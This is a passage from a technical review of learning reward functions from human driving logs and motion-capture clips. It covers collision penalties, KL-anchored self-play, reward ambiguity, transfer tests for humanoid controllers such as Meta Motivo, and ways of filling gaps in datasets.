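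*TreeIRL* keeps a similar division but replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Tomov and colleagues at the self-driving company Motional trained the network on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. At each moment, a search program simulates many sequences of actions and keeps the promising ones. The network scores these, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The search mainly handles safety and progress, while the network chooses, for instance, between slowing gradually and slowing abruptly.

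The team changed the training in two ways that would help with other logs too. It gave less weight to later parts of each trajectory, because drivers respond to events that no model could have predicted, such as a light turning green. It also used a loss that gives less weight to examples the network already predicts well:

loss = −(1 − P)^γ · log P

where P is the probability the network assigns to the driver's choice. With γ = 2, a choice predicted at 90 per cent has its usual loss multiplied by 0.01, and one predicted at 50 per cent by 0.25. This should increase the influence of unusual choices, though it also means that the network no longer matches how often each choice occurs.

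Tomov and colleagues tested the system over more than 500 miles of real driving around Las Vegas, which is better evidence than simulation alone. But the version they tested only followed lanes and adjusted its speed to traffic, so its reward would need further testing before anyone used it to choose when to change lanes.

Other recent work adds features that involve other road users. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates traffic scenarios, uses time headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed) and inverse time-to-collision (the closing speed divided by the gap), and finds their weights with maximum-entropy learning. These features make a reward more sensitive to errors in the log. If the recorded headways are longer than normal, as they seem to be in Waymo's data, the fitted reward will favour long headways.

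Matching averages can also produce behavior that no recorded driver shows. If half the drivers keep a one-second headway and the rest keep three seconds, a model that always keeps two seconds has the correct average. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) instead trains a reward model to represent the styles of individual drivers. In the same scenario, the model's output varied less within a style than between styles, as it should. Learning individual styles requires several drives by each person, which anonymous traffic tracks don't provide.

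### Discriminators and the urge to crash

A discriminator can replace the features altogether. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), methods that use a discriminator run the policy in a simulator during training, so the policy also learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to.

Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, trained simulated road users with the reward

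r = log D − log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an observation and action come from real traffic. The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, so D is small and the reward is negative. If D is 0.1, each step costs 2.2. A car that drives for 80 steps loses 176 in total, while a car that crashes at once, which ends its drive, loses only 2.2. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that this often leads agents to end the drive as fast as possible.

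An earlier fix was to add 5 to every reward, which turns −2.2 into +2.8. But if a stronger discriminator outputs 0.005, the reward becomes −5.3 + 5 = −0.3, which is negative again. The team therefore recalculates the added amount in every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

This works as a hand-set crash penalty. If the target is 1 per step, a crash with 50 steps left forfeits about 50, ignoring discounting, and one with 2 steps left forfeits about 2. The penalty depends on when the crash happens but not on how bad it is. A separate collision term would be easier to check.

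### Staying close to the recorded path

The simplest reward compares the car's position with the recorded one. In *DriveMLP* (2026), the reward depends on how far the car's position and speed are from the expert's. A training drive ends once the car strays too far, because the recorded reactions of other road users no longer fit the car's behaviour. Minimising these deviations amounts to maximising the likelihood of the expert's path under Gaussian noise, since the logarithm of a Gaussian is a negative squared distance plus a constant.

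A reward based on distance from the recorded drive is easy to compute, but it penalises every deviation. A driver who sets off one second later than the recorded driver and then travels at the same 10 metres per second stays 10 metres behind, although both drives may be equally good.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, combined a distance reward with an explicit collision term:

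r = −(distance from the recorded position) − λ·(1 if the car overlaps another road user, otherwise 0)

They first trained a model at Waymo to imitate recorded traffic, then fine-tuned it with this reward. The table shows results for their smaller model on Waymo's realism benchmark. The collision score measures agreement with the log, so a model scores well mostly by not colliding.

| Training | Collision score (higher is better) | Average distance from the log |
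|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.544 | 6.33 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 0.834 | 2.41 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 2 | 0.863 | 2.44 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 5 | 0.844 | 2.84 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 10 | 0.831 | 3.06 m |

Most of the improvement came without any collision term. Training in simulation kept the model closer to the recorded paths, which rarely collide. A moderate collision penalty helped a little more, but a large one made both measures worse. The team suggests this is because collisions are a sparse and noisy signal, whereas distance gives useful feedback at every step. The false collisions in the log may also lower the score of a model that avoids every collision.

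### Reward models that learn a scoring rule

Some recent papers use the language of inverse reinforcement learning for a different task. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a "reward world model" for a system that turns camera images into a driving path. A simulator scored each path by hand-written rules, such as whether the car causes a collision, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights and makes progress, and the model learned to predict eight of these scores.

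Some of the example paths came from human driving, but the rules determined which paths were good. The reward model can therefore judge driving better than the rules only by accident. If the rules give full marks for pulling out just in front of a cyclist, the reward model will learn to give full marks for it too, even if no recorded driver ever did it.

Such a model can still be useful because it predicts the scores directly from camera images, so training doesn't need a slow simulator to render the images. But in this case, reinforcement learning raised the overall benchmark score only slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9, on a test with just 136 scenes. That result came from the best of three settings for how strongly the system should keep imitating human paths. The other two scored below 74.4.

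The separate scores changed more. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.3 to 96.9. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues' reward adds the scores together, so more progress can make up for a collision. The benchmark instead multiplies the other scores by the collision score, so a serious at-fault collision reduces the total to zero.

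*DriveReward* (2026) also learns from judgements of driving, in the form of labelled paths. Ordinary datasets contain few failures, so the paper adds constructed examples of faulty driving. Its reward model, which is fairly small at a billion parameters, worked about as well as rule-based rewards for training driving policies. This is a sensible way to teach a model about failures, but that knowledge comes from the labels and constructed examples rather than from the logs.

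### Half an hour of driving as a penalty

Cornelisse and colleagues used human driving as a penalty instead of fitting a reward. They call the method spiced self-play, because a small amount of human data changes the result the way a pinch of spice changes a dish. It has two stages:

1. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the recording car's path in 200 Waymo scenarios, or 30 minutes of driving. The team then freezes this policy, which they call the anchor.
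2. A new policy learns by self-play, in which it controls every road user in the simulation, with the +1 and −1 rewards described earlier. In every situation it reaches, training also penalises the difference between its action probabilities and the anchor's, with a weight of 0.075.

The second stage runs for 20 billion simulated steps, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. When the anchor alone controlled a single car among replayed traffic, it reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenarios, compared with 97 per cent for the final policy. Most of the driving skill therefore comes from self-play, and the anchor mainly influences driving style.

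The table gives results for 10,000 test scenarios in which the policy controlled one car among replayed traffic. The imitation model, SMART, predicts traffic step by step, much as a language model predicts text, and had some further training in simulation.

| Method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
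| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | Full training set (at least 52 days) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little difference. Ten minutes led to fewer at-fault collisions than self-play alone but more collisions in total. A collision counts as at-fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the car is moving towards it. The extra collisions may therefore be largely an effect of replay, since a replayed car is more likely to hit a car that drives more slowly than the recorded one did.

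The policy also left the road more often with human data than without it. Map errors may explain some of this. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recording car's actions in the simulator, the simulated car left the road in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, or 1.2 per cent after the actions were rounded to those available in the simulator. A policy that follows human paths closely will probably repeat some of these events, whether or not the real car left the road.

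The remaining collisions were much milder. The team estimated how much each at-fault collision would change the car's velocity. Serious injury becomes much more likely when that change exceeds 15 miles per hour. Without human data, 23.3 per cent of the 213 collisions (about 50) exceeded this threshold. With the penalty, 2.0 per cent of 62 (about one) did.

With the penalty, cars also drove less hurriedly, taking an average of 64 steps to finish instead of 38. Discounting encourages haste, because at the paper's factor of 0.99 per step, a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and one reached after 64 steps is worth 0.53. Nothing in the hand-written reward favours a normal speed, so that preference had to come from the anchor.

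The method needs more recorded data than the 30-minute anchor. Self-play also used maps, starting positions and goals from 50,000 Waymo scenarios, totalling 125 hours. With only ten scenarios, the at-fault rate was 14 per cent even with the anchor. The result is still useful, because maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than good examples of driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues also suggest that so little driving may have been enough because Waymo's data are so uniform. Their comparison with imitation partly addresses this concern, since 30 minutes from the same dataset was far too little for SMART. But it doesn't show that 30 minutes would be enough for a dataset with more varied roads and customs. A random sample of 200 scenarios has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one scenario out of 200, so the anchor is bound to miss many uncommon behaviours.

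In difficult scenes, the 30-minute policy's lead over imitation almost disappears, although the paper's main text describes the margins as unchanged. On the 200 test scenarios where the recording car's path crossed the most other paths, the policy had an at-fault rate of 2.6 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for imitation of the full set and 4.9 per cent without human data. These scenes are probably a better guide to how much the policy has learned about giving way.

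### When a penalty is the same as a reward

A penalty for departing from a cloned policy can be equivalent to a learned reward, depending on how one measures the departure. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and gives a different answer if they swap places. Let π be the policy in training, τ the cloned policy, a an action and o an observation. With π first, the divergence is the average of log π(a|o) − log τ(a|o) over the actions that π chooses. It follows that

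E[r] − λ·KL(π‖τ) = E[r + λ·log τ(a|o)] + λ·H(π)

where r is the task reward, E the average over the actions of π, and H(π) its entropy. The penalty therefore amounts to a reward of λ·log τ(a|o) for each action, plus a bonus for unpredictability. An action to which the cloned policy gives a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69λ, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6λ.

The right-hand side is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. According to *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator followed such an objective. Over a whole drive, the equivalence holds only if future rewards include the penalty, so that the policy also avoids actions that lead to larger penalties later.

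Jiang and colleagues put the trained policy first, as in this formula. Spiced self-play uses the other direction, KL(τ‖π), which averages over the actions the *cloned* policy would choose. Minimising it is behaviour cloning with the cloned policy as the teacher, but in the situations the new policy reaches. This penalty doesn't correspond to a fixed reward for each action, because it depends on the probabilities of actions the car didn't take.

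An invented example shows how much the direction matters. At a junction, the cloned policy has a 0.60 probability of yielding, 0.39 of going and 0.01 of swerving.

| New policy (yield, go, swerve) | KL(π‖τ), equivalent to a reward | KL(τ‖π), used in spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always yields (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| Swerves half the time (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) | 1.61 | 0.64 |

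The reward-like direction penalises swerving most because the cloned policy almost never swerves. The other direction penalises the policy that no longer goes more heavily, because the cloned policy goes 39 per cent of the time.

For a small dataset, the direction used in spiced self-play has an advantage. It penalises the policy relatively little for an emergency manoeuvre missing from the 30 minutes of data, as long as the policy still gives some probability to the recorded options. But the policy also has to keep some probability on the anchor's mistakes, and this anchor makes many. Cornelisse and colleagues don't compare the two directions, so it is unclear how much the choice contributed to their result.

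### Learning the cost of a crash

The recordings are a poor source for the collision weight, the most important weight in a driving reward. Suppose we add a feature to the maximum-entropy model that equals 1 for a trajectory with a collision and 0 otherwise. If the log contains no collisions, the feature's average in the log is 0, but its expected value under the model is always slightly above 0. Every update therefore makes the weight more negative, without converging. Its final size depends on when training stops or how strongly the designer penalises large weights, not on how much drivers want to avoid a crash.

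False collisions make the collision weight settle, but at the wrong value. Suppose 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths contain one, as in Cornelisse's sample of Waymo's data, and half of the candidate paths collide but are otherwise equal to the rest. The weight would then settle at ln(0.042/0.958), or about −3.1. Harsh braking had a weight of −0.69 in the earlier example, so a crash would be penalised only about 4.5 times as much as harsh braking.

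Hand-written penalties are often far too small as well. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before each of nine published reward functions scored staying parked higher than driving. Even under the strictest one, the car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

The reward in spiced self-play would also fail this test. If the reward is 1 for success, −C for a crash that ends the drive and 0 for staying parked, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the probability of a crash is below 1/(1 + C). With C = 1, that threshold is 50 per cent. The trained policy crashes much less often than that because it can usually reach its goal without crashing. A nine-second drive at 16 miles per hour covers 0.04 miles, so C would have to be about 5 million for the threshold to match the rate assumed earlier, of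 five crashes per million miles.

A penalty of that size would make training difficult. An untrained policy that crashes often would learn to stay parked, and results in the Waymo experiment were worse even at λ = 10. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The alternative is to leave collisions out of the sum and rule out dangerous paths before using the learned reward to choose among the rest. Motional's experience supports this. Its earlier system, DriveIRL, used a learned reward to choose among simpler candidate paths, and the safety driver had to take over several times. Adding a rule-based filter made the system substantially safer.

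A filter has to predict where other road users will go, and Tomov and colleagues found that it could sometimes reject every candidate that DriveIRL offered. It also needs a margin, because passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare does not count as a collision. A penalty that applies only on contact gives no direct guidance about how much room to leave, so human driving is useful here. Cars trained by self-play without human data had an explicit collision penalty, yet they squeezed through narrow gaps and caused three times as many collisions as those trained with the 30-minute anchor.

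The evidence therefore favours combining explicit rules with a reward learned from the logs. The rules should cover collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, where the logs have almost no examples or are wrong. The logs are much better at showing how large a gap people leave, how early they brake and when they give way. Whoever combines the two should repeat the comparison by Knox and colleagues on the finished reward, including the learned part, and check that a drive ending in a crash never scores higher than staying parked.

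## Testing whether the reward carries over to a new task

A reward can work well for the behaviour in its training data and still fail when the agent has to do something else. In the clearest example, from motion capture, Peng and colleagues had a simulated human character move in a commanded direction at a commanded speed, drawn at random from 1 to 5 metres per second. They changed only the clips used to train the style reward. The task score runs from 0 for the lowest possible total reward to 1 for the highest.

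| Clips | Total length | Number of clips | Performers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 230 s | 9 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Running | 204 s | 47 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 56 | 8 | 0.90 |

With walking clips, the character only walked, so it never reached the higher speeds. With running clips, it couldn't match the lower speeds. With the mixed clips, it walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and switched to a fast run as the commanded speed approached 4.5.

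The mixed set is probably the other two combined, since its figures are the sums of theirs. This makes it twice as long, but length doesn't seem to be what mattered. When the team fixed the commanded speed at 1 metre per second, a single 18-second clip of a zombie-like walk was enough for a score of 0.94. That task is easier, but the clip covered everything the task required.

These scores are probably a best case for transfer, because each policy had its own new discriminator instead of a frozen one.

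### Why the character keeps walking

The character keeps walking because sprinting would lose it more style reward than it would gain in task reward. Suppose the commanded speed is 5 metres per second and the clips show only walking. Sprinting earns a task reward of 1.0 per step and a style reward of 0.2, while walking earns 0.5 for the task and 0.95 for style. If both rewards have a weight of 0.5, sprinting scores 0.5·1.0 + 0.5·0.2 = 0.60 and walking scores 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·0.95 = 0.725, so the policy learns to walk.

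| Weight on the task | Weight on style | Sprinting | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.815 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.635 |

A task weight above 0.6 makes sprinting the better choice. But the clips contain no example of a good sprint, so the character will probably reach the right speed with an odd gait.

The tipping point also moves if the discriminator keeps training. Once the character walks just like the performers, the ideal style reward for walking falls to 0.75. With equal weights, walking then scores 0.625, barely more than sprinting. Raising the task weight from 0.5 to 0.53 is enough to make sprinting score higher, which can switch the character from walking to sprinting.

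Likewise, if a style reward is learned only from city driving, a car that has to join a freeway may earn the most reward by driving up the ramp at city speed.

### Many rewards fit the same recordings

Walking clips don't show whether the performers disliked running or had no reason to run. A reward that heavily penalizes running fits the clips as well as one that rates running slightly below walking. The two lead to different behavior only when a task calls for running.

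Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of all rewards compatible with a behaviour its feasible set. Even unlimited recordings of the behaviour don't narrow this set to a single reward. If we assume only that the recorded behaviour was optimal, the set includes a reward of zero for everything, because every behaviour is optimal under that reward.

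Reward shaping is one way to construct different rewards that favour the same behaviour. Take any reward r for moving from state s to state s′, and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards, each state's Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided that Φ is zero at the end. The agent can't change where it started, so r and r′ rank all behaviours in the same order.

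For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a door and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. It starts far from the door, takes one step to a nearer spot and a second step to the door. Let Φ be 5 at the nearer spot and 0 elsewhere. The first step now earns 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 and the second earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, so the total is still 1.

A learned reward can fail to carry over if it depends on the state and the action instead of on the states before and after the action. In the original room, a step forward from the starting point always succeeds, so a reward of 5 for attempting that step explains the behaviour as well as a reward of 5 for completing it. If ice on the floor makes the robot slip and stay where it is, each attempt still earns 5, and the robot never reaches the spot where the next step would lose it 4. It would earn 50 by slipping ten times, but only 1 by walking around the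 ice to the door.

The style reward in *AMP* avoids this error because it compares two successive states, and a robot that slips stays in the same place. But it doesn't remove the uncertainty about unrecorded movements.

### Choosing the average reward

Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods for choosing among compatible rewards into three groups. Some pick any compatible reward, which works only if that reward is close to the true one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The rest minimise the average loss over many compatible rewards.

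Lazzati and Metelli also use an average, and they derive a formula for it. A policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. Averaging this total over many rewards therefore gives the same result as calculating it once with the average reward, so a developer needs to train only one policy, on the average reward.

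Deciding which rewards to average over is difficult because the feasible set is unbounded, and the average doesn't exist until someone sets a limit. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some behaviours more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration, and they construct alternatives without this bias.

The limit matters even more if the designer adds a task reward. Suppose walking earns 1, and the clips are compatible with any reward for sprinting from a lower limit up to 1. The average reward for sprinting is then 0 if the lower limit is −1, and −4 if it is −9. If the task adds 2 for sprinting, the totals become 2 and −2, so the agent sprints under the first limit and walks under the second, even though the clips are identical.

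Averaging is a reasonable way to choose when there is no other information, but it can't recover what the performers thought of sprinting. The method also requires recorded actions and assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it can't be applied directly to motion clips.

### An early test of generalisation

The same uncertainty can cause failures in very simple tasks. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests several learning methods on a task in which a point must move across a plane to a goal at the centre. Each method learns from the same four demonstrations. The methods based on maximum entropy learned an X-shaped reward, high along the recorded paths and low everywhere else. This reward fits the demonstrations, but it gives a policy that starts between the arms of the X hardly any guidance about which way to go.

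BC-IRL instead evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. After each policy update, it compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones, then adjusts the reward to bring them closer. Because the policy explores during training, the reward also has to guide it when it leaves the recorded paths. In this task, BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that depends on the distance to the goal from every direction.

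The team then trained new policies from starting points that did not overlap with the old ones. After 5 million steps, the policies finished an average of 0.04 from the goal with the BC-IRL reward and 0.53 with the reward from AIRL, an adversarial method. The AIRL figure has a standard error of 0.78 over three runs, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. After 15 million steps, the AIRL distance fell to 0.08. The AIRL reward peaked near the goal, but the policy needed much more training to reach it.

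A harder test used a robot arm. In the 100 demonstrations, the goals were inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the new goals came from larger cubes. The table shows how often the arm got within 10 centimetres of the goal.

| Side of the new cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old BC-IRL policy | Old AIRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
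| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

The original cube fills less than 5 per cent of the largest one, so a success rate of 76 per cent is good. Training a new policy on the transferred reward usually worked better than reusing the old policy. But for AIRL in the largest cube, the new policy did no better than the old one because the reward gave too little guidance.

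BC-IRL needs recorded actions, and every demonstration in these experiments had the same clear goal. The results show that better generalisation is possible, but not that it would work on motion-capture libraries, which usually have neither recorded actions nor a single clear goal.

### Meta Motivo

Meta Motivo is a model from researchers at Meta that controls a simulated human body and can attempt a new task without further training. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained it on 8,902 unlabelled motions from AMASS, about 29 hours in total, after removing those that involved objects. The user writes a task reward as a formula, and the model selects a suitable policy from a large family it has already learned.

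This works because the value of an action is a sum over states:

value = Σ (expected future visits to s′) · r(s′)

where later visits count for less. The expected visits depend on the policy but not on the reward, so a network can learn to predict them before anyone has chosen a task. Meta Motivo uses two networks, F and B, which each output a list of 256 numbers. F describes where a policy will lead from the current state and action, and B describes a possible future state. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives an estimate of how often the agent will visit that state, relative to how common the state is in the stored data.

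Each policy in the family has its own code z, which is also a list of 256 numbers. To find the code for a new reward, the program takes a sample of stored states and calculates

z = average of B(s)·r(s)

In the experiments, the team gave high-reward states extra weight in this average. Finding the code and running the policy for 300 steps, or ten seconds of movement, took about 12 seconds.

The motion clips influence the policies during training, so the style is already part of the policies when the user supplies a task. The program converts short pieces of the clips into codes in the same way, and a discriminator rewards each policy for visiting the states in the piece that shares its code.

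Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on 45 task rewards and compared it with a separate policy trained from scratch for each one. Meta Motivo averaged 61 per cent of the task-specific policies' scores, and a larger version averaged 72 per cent. The comparison is strict, because the team took the best of five training runs for each task-specific policy. The same kind of model trained without motion clips reached 10 per cent and couldn't stay standing.

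The table shows the smaller model's results by type of task.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of task-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 87% |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 71% |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% |
| Rotating | 6 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues also showed 50 people pairs of videos, one from each kind of policy. On the reward tasks, the raters found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of comparisons and the task-specific policy in 4 per cent. They judged the two about equally successful, although the task-specific policies had earned more reward. Part of the reward gap in the table may therefore make no visible difference to how well the task is done.

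The clips also determine details that the reward formula leaves out. When the team rewarded only high horizontal speed, in any direction, Meta Motivo ran straight forward. Most of the running clips probably show forward running too. This helps if the user wants ordinary running, but if a task needs sideways movement, the reward has to specify that direction.

A policy can move naturally and still fail its task. Raters sometimes judged Meta Motivo more human-like on tasks they thought it had failed completely, and the tennis policies moved well but missed the ball.

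### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing a reward on a new task, starting with the cheapest steps.

1. **List what the task demands.** Use quantities that the recordings also contain, such as speed, turning rate, body height and contact with the ground. Include transitions, such as starting to run from a walk. Then count how many seconds of data meet each demand and how many different people or places they come from. For the task of Peng and colleagues, a simple chart of the speeds in the walking clips would probably have predicted the failure.

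2. **Measure the distance from the data.** For each movement the task needs, find the most similar recorded movement. To learn what counts as far, do the same for some recordings from performers or places left out of the training data. If 95 per cent of these have a match within a distance of 1, a required movement whose closest match is at 3 lies well outside the data. Tirinzoni and colleagues set such a limit by eye. They measured the cost of turning one set of poses into another, and treated movements more than 4.5 apart as different behaviours. If no example of the required movement exists, compare only what the task specifies, such as speed and height.

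3. **Hold out one behaviour.** Remove every clip of it, train the reward on the rest, and train a policy on a task that needs it. Removing jogging tests whether the reward works between two recorded behaviours, while removing running tests whether it works beyond them. If the mixed set of Peng and colleagues is indeed the other two combined, their results are already such a test. For a frozen reward, a cheaper check is to score the held-out clips directly, along with damaged copies in which, say, one leg moves a quarter of a second late. The originals should usually score higher.

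4. **Vary the style weight.** Train policies with several weights, including zero, and run each setting at least three times. Record the task score and an independent measure of naturalness, such as human ratings. If the task score suddenly rises at a lower style weight while the movement becomes unnatural, the policy has probably switched to a behaviour that the clips don't contain.

5. **Compare with a policy trained on the task alone.** Use the same body, simulator and number of training steps. If this policy also fails, the clips are unlikely to be the main problem. Its score isn't an upper limit, though, because clips can help a policy discover movements it would not find by itself. On one crawling task, Meta Motivo scored 32 per cent higher than the task-specific policy.

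The same steps work for driving. Before moving a reward from ordinary junctions to roundabouts, for example, a researcher would list the approach speeds, the gaps that drivers accept and the sharpness of the curve. The held-out behaviour could be all driving at one type of junction. As with overlapping windows, all driving from one location should stay in the same set. For the last comparison, the policy trained on the task alone can come from self-play without human data.

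### Symptoms and likely causes

A low score on the new task can have several causes, and new recordings help with only some of them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails only on demands that the clips don't cover, and a lower style weight improves the score but makes the movement unnatural | Missing data | Add a few clips of the behaviour and retrain |
| The clips contain the behaviour, but the policy repeats a few others | Mode collapse, often with rare examples | Match the policy's movements to the clips; sample the neglected clips more often |
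| Training runs with the same data and settings give very different results | Poor optimiser | Run more seeds, train longer or use a larger network |
| The policy settles for a safe substitute, such as shuffling instead of a flip | Poor optimiser | Start some attempts in the middle of the difficult movement |
| Progress is very slow from new starting points but eventually succeeds | Reward too flat away from the data | Plot the reward along a path from the new start to the goal |
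| The movement is natural, but the policy neglects the task even where the clips cover it | Style weight too high, or no task context in the prior | Lower the weight; then add the context |
| The policy completes the task but moves unnaturally, even where the clips cover it | Style weight too low, or a policy exploiting a frozen reward | Raise the weight; look for unnatural movements with high style rewards |
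| The policy can't reproduce even single clips, and some joints stay at their limits | Body mismatch | Train a policy to track the converted clips one at a time |
| The policy trained on the task alone also fails | Task reward, physical limits or too little training | Test an easier version of the task without a style reward |

Several causes can occur together, so it is safer to change one thing at a time. Starting with checks of the single-clip tracking and the policy trained on the task alone can save a lot of work, because neither depends on the style reward.

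### Diagnosing Meta Motivo's failures

The detailed results for Meta Motivo show why averages by type of task can mislead. When the character had to hold a face-down crawling posture without moving, the model reached 90 per cent of the task-specific policy's score. When it had to crawl at a speed of 2 in the same posture, the model reached only 8 per cent. If the speed is in metres per second, it is faster than most people ever crawl, so the clips are unlikely to contain it. The task-specific policy scored 292 out of a possible 300, so the body can move this way, and missing data is the most likely explanation for the model's low score.

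In the arm-raising tasks, by contrast, the clips seem adequate, and the training process is the more likely problem. When the character had to stand with both hands at medium height, Meta Motivo averaged 87, compared with 268 for the task-specific policy. But the standard deviation over five training runs was 98, so some runs must have done far better than others with the same clips. When the character had to walk with its hands at that height, the model reached 78 per cent of the task-specific score.

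In another test, the model had to reach 50 poses that the team had picked by hand from recorded motions. It never reached 16 of them. Only 12 of the 50 poses came from motions outside the training set, so at least four of the 16 came from motions in it. The larger model also raised the average success rate from 48 to 66 per cent, so missing data can't explain all of these failures either. The task-specific policy also failed on one of the 16, the pose before a throw. The body may be unable to reach that pose, or the pose may be too unstable to hold.

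The handstand is harder to diagnose. The task-specific policy scored 251 out of 300, so the body can do one. Two of the 50 poses are handstands, so the recordings contain some, but they may all be in the motions set aside for testing. The model may have had too few examples or failed to learn from those it had. Counting the handstands in the training set and then sampling them more often would help distinguish these explanations before anyone pays for new recordings.

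## Filling the gaps in a dataset

New recordings are expensive and only help if the behaviour is missing from the dataset. Filling other gaps means changing how often training uses the existing data, or adding judgements of quality, which more recordings of the same kind can't provide.

### Adding clips of an absent behaviour

A few well-chosen clips can add a behaviour that a library lacks. Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground in various positions, and their simulated character learned to recover from a fall and carry on with its task. It also learned a movement that none of the clips contained, tucking into a roll when it fell forwards, which let it start getting up sooner.

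The roll is plausible because the discriminator lets the character join short pieces of different clips. However, the team only describes the roll and gives no success rate for the recoveries, so the example is encouraging but doesn't show how often they work.

To train on these clips, Peng and colleagues also had to switch off their usual rule against touching the ground, because it would have ended every attempt before the character could get up.

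A full-size robot needs more preparation. In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to walk, run and get up on the Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid. They used their own recordings and selected BONES-SEED clips, with separate pools for walking and getting up. During training, the discriminator compares the robot's movement with the walking pool if its torso is at least 0.9 metres high and within about 45 degrees of vertical, and with the getting-up pool otherwise.

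The team first had a simulated robot track the converted clips. Using its movements as the examples removed many errors in ground contact and joint angles. Early in training, the robot received temporary help with getting up. With the finished policy, the simulated robot got up in 96.8 per cent of trials that began on the ground. After 97.0 per cent of pushes, it recovered and returned to the commanded movement. The real robot got up and walked on without switching to another controller.

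The fixed rule may cause problems when someone adds another behaviour. *UniReLo* (2026) points out that such methods depend on transition criteria chosen in advance. A robot that squats to pick up a box could easily have its torso below 0.9 metres, and the rule would then classify it as fallen and reward it for standing up.

Combining existing clips in new ways is cheaper than recording new ones. *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026) joins compatible parts of recorded recoveries into new ways of getting up, adapts them to the terrain, and uses an expert policy to check that they are physically feasible. This can multiply the number of movements in a small collection, but it can't produce a movement whose parts nobody recorded.

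Some behaviour missing from a dataset, such as a surprise fall or a crash on a public road, cannot be recorded on request. Simulated self-play, however, produces many collisions that the task reward can penalise.

### Reweighting rare behaviour

If the library already contains the behaviour, the easiest remedy is to sample clips of it more often. This requires labels that identify the clips. It also doesn't add variety, since a library with eight recordings of a kick still has only eight, however often they are sampled.

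A fixed set of weights also has to suit every situation. Running clips are useful when a target is far away but a hindrance when it is two steps ahead. Mo and colleagues therefore learn weights that depend on the task context, such as the target's position.

Their method trains two small networks, one for the context c and one for a ten-frame piece of movement x. Each outputs a list of 128 numbers, and the relevance R(c, x) measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. Training uses two kinds of evidence:

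- **The policy's own attempts.** When an action turns out better than expected, training raises the relevance of the accompanying movement to that context, compared with other movements in the batch.
- **The recorded clips.** A policy that has barely learned to walk can't show that running would be useful. A further term therefore pulls each context towards the recorded movements and away from the policy's own.

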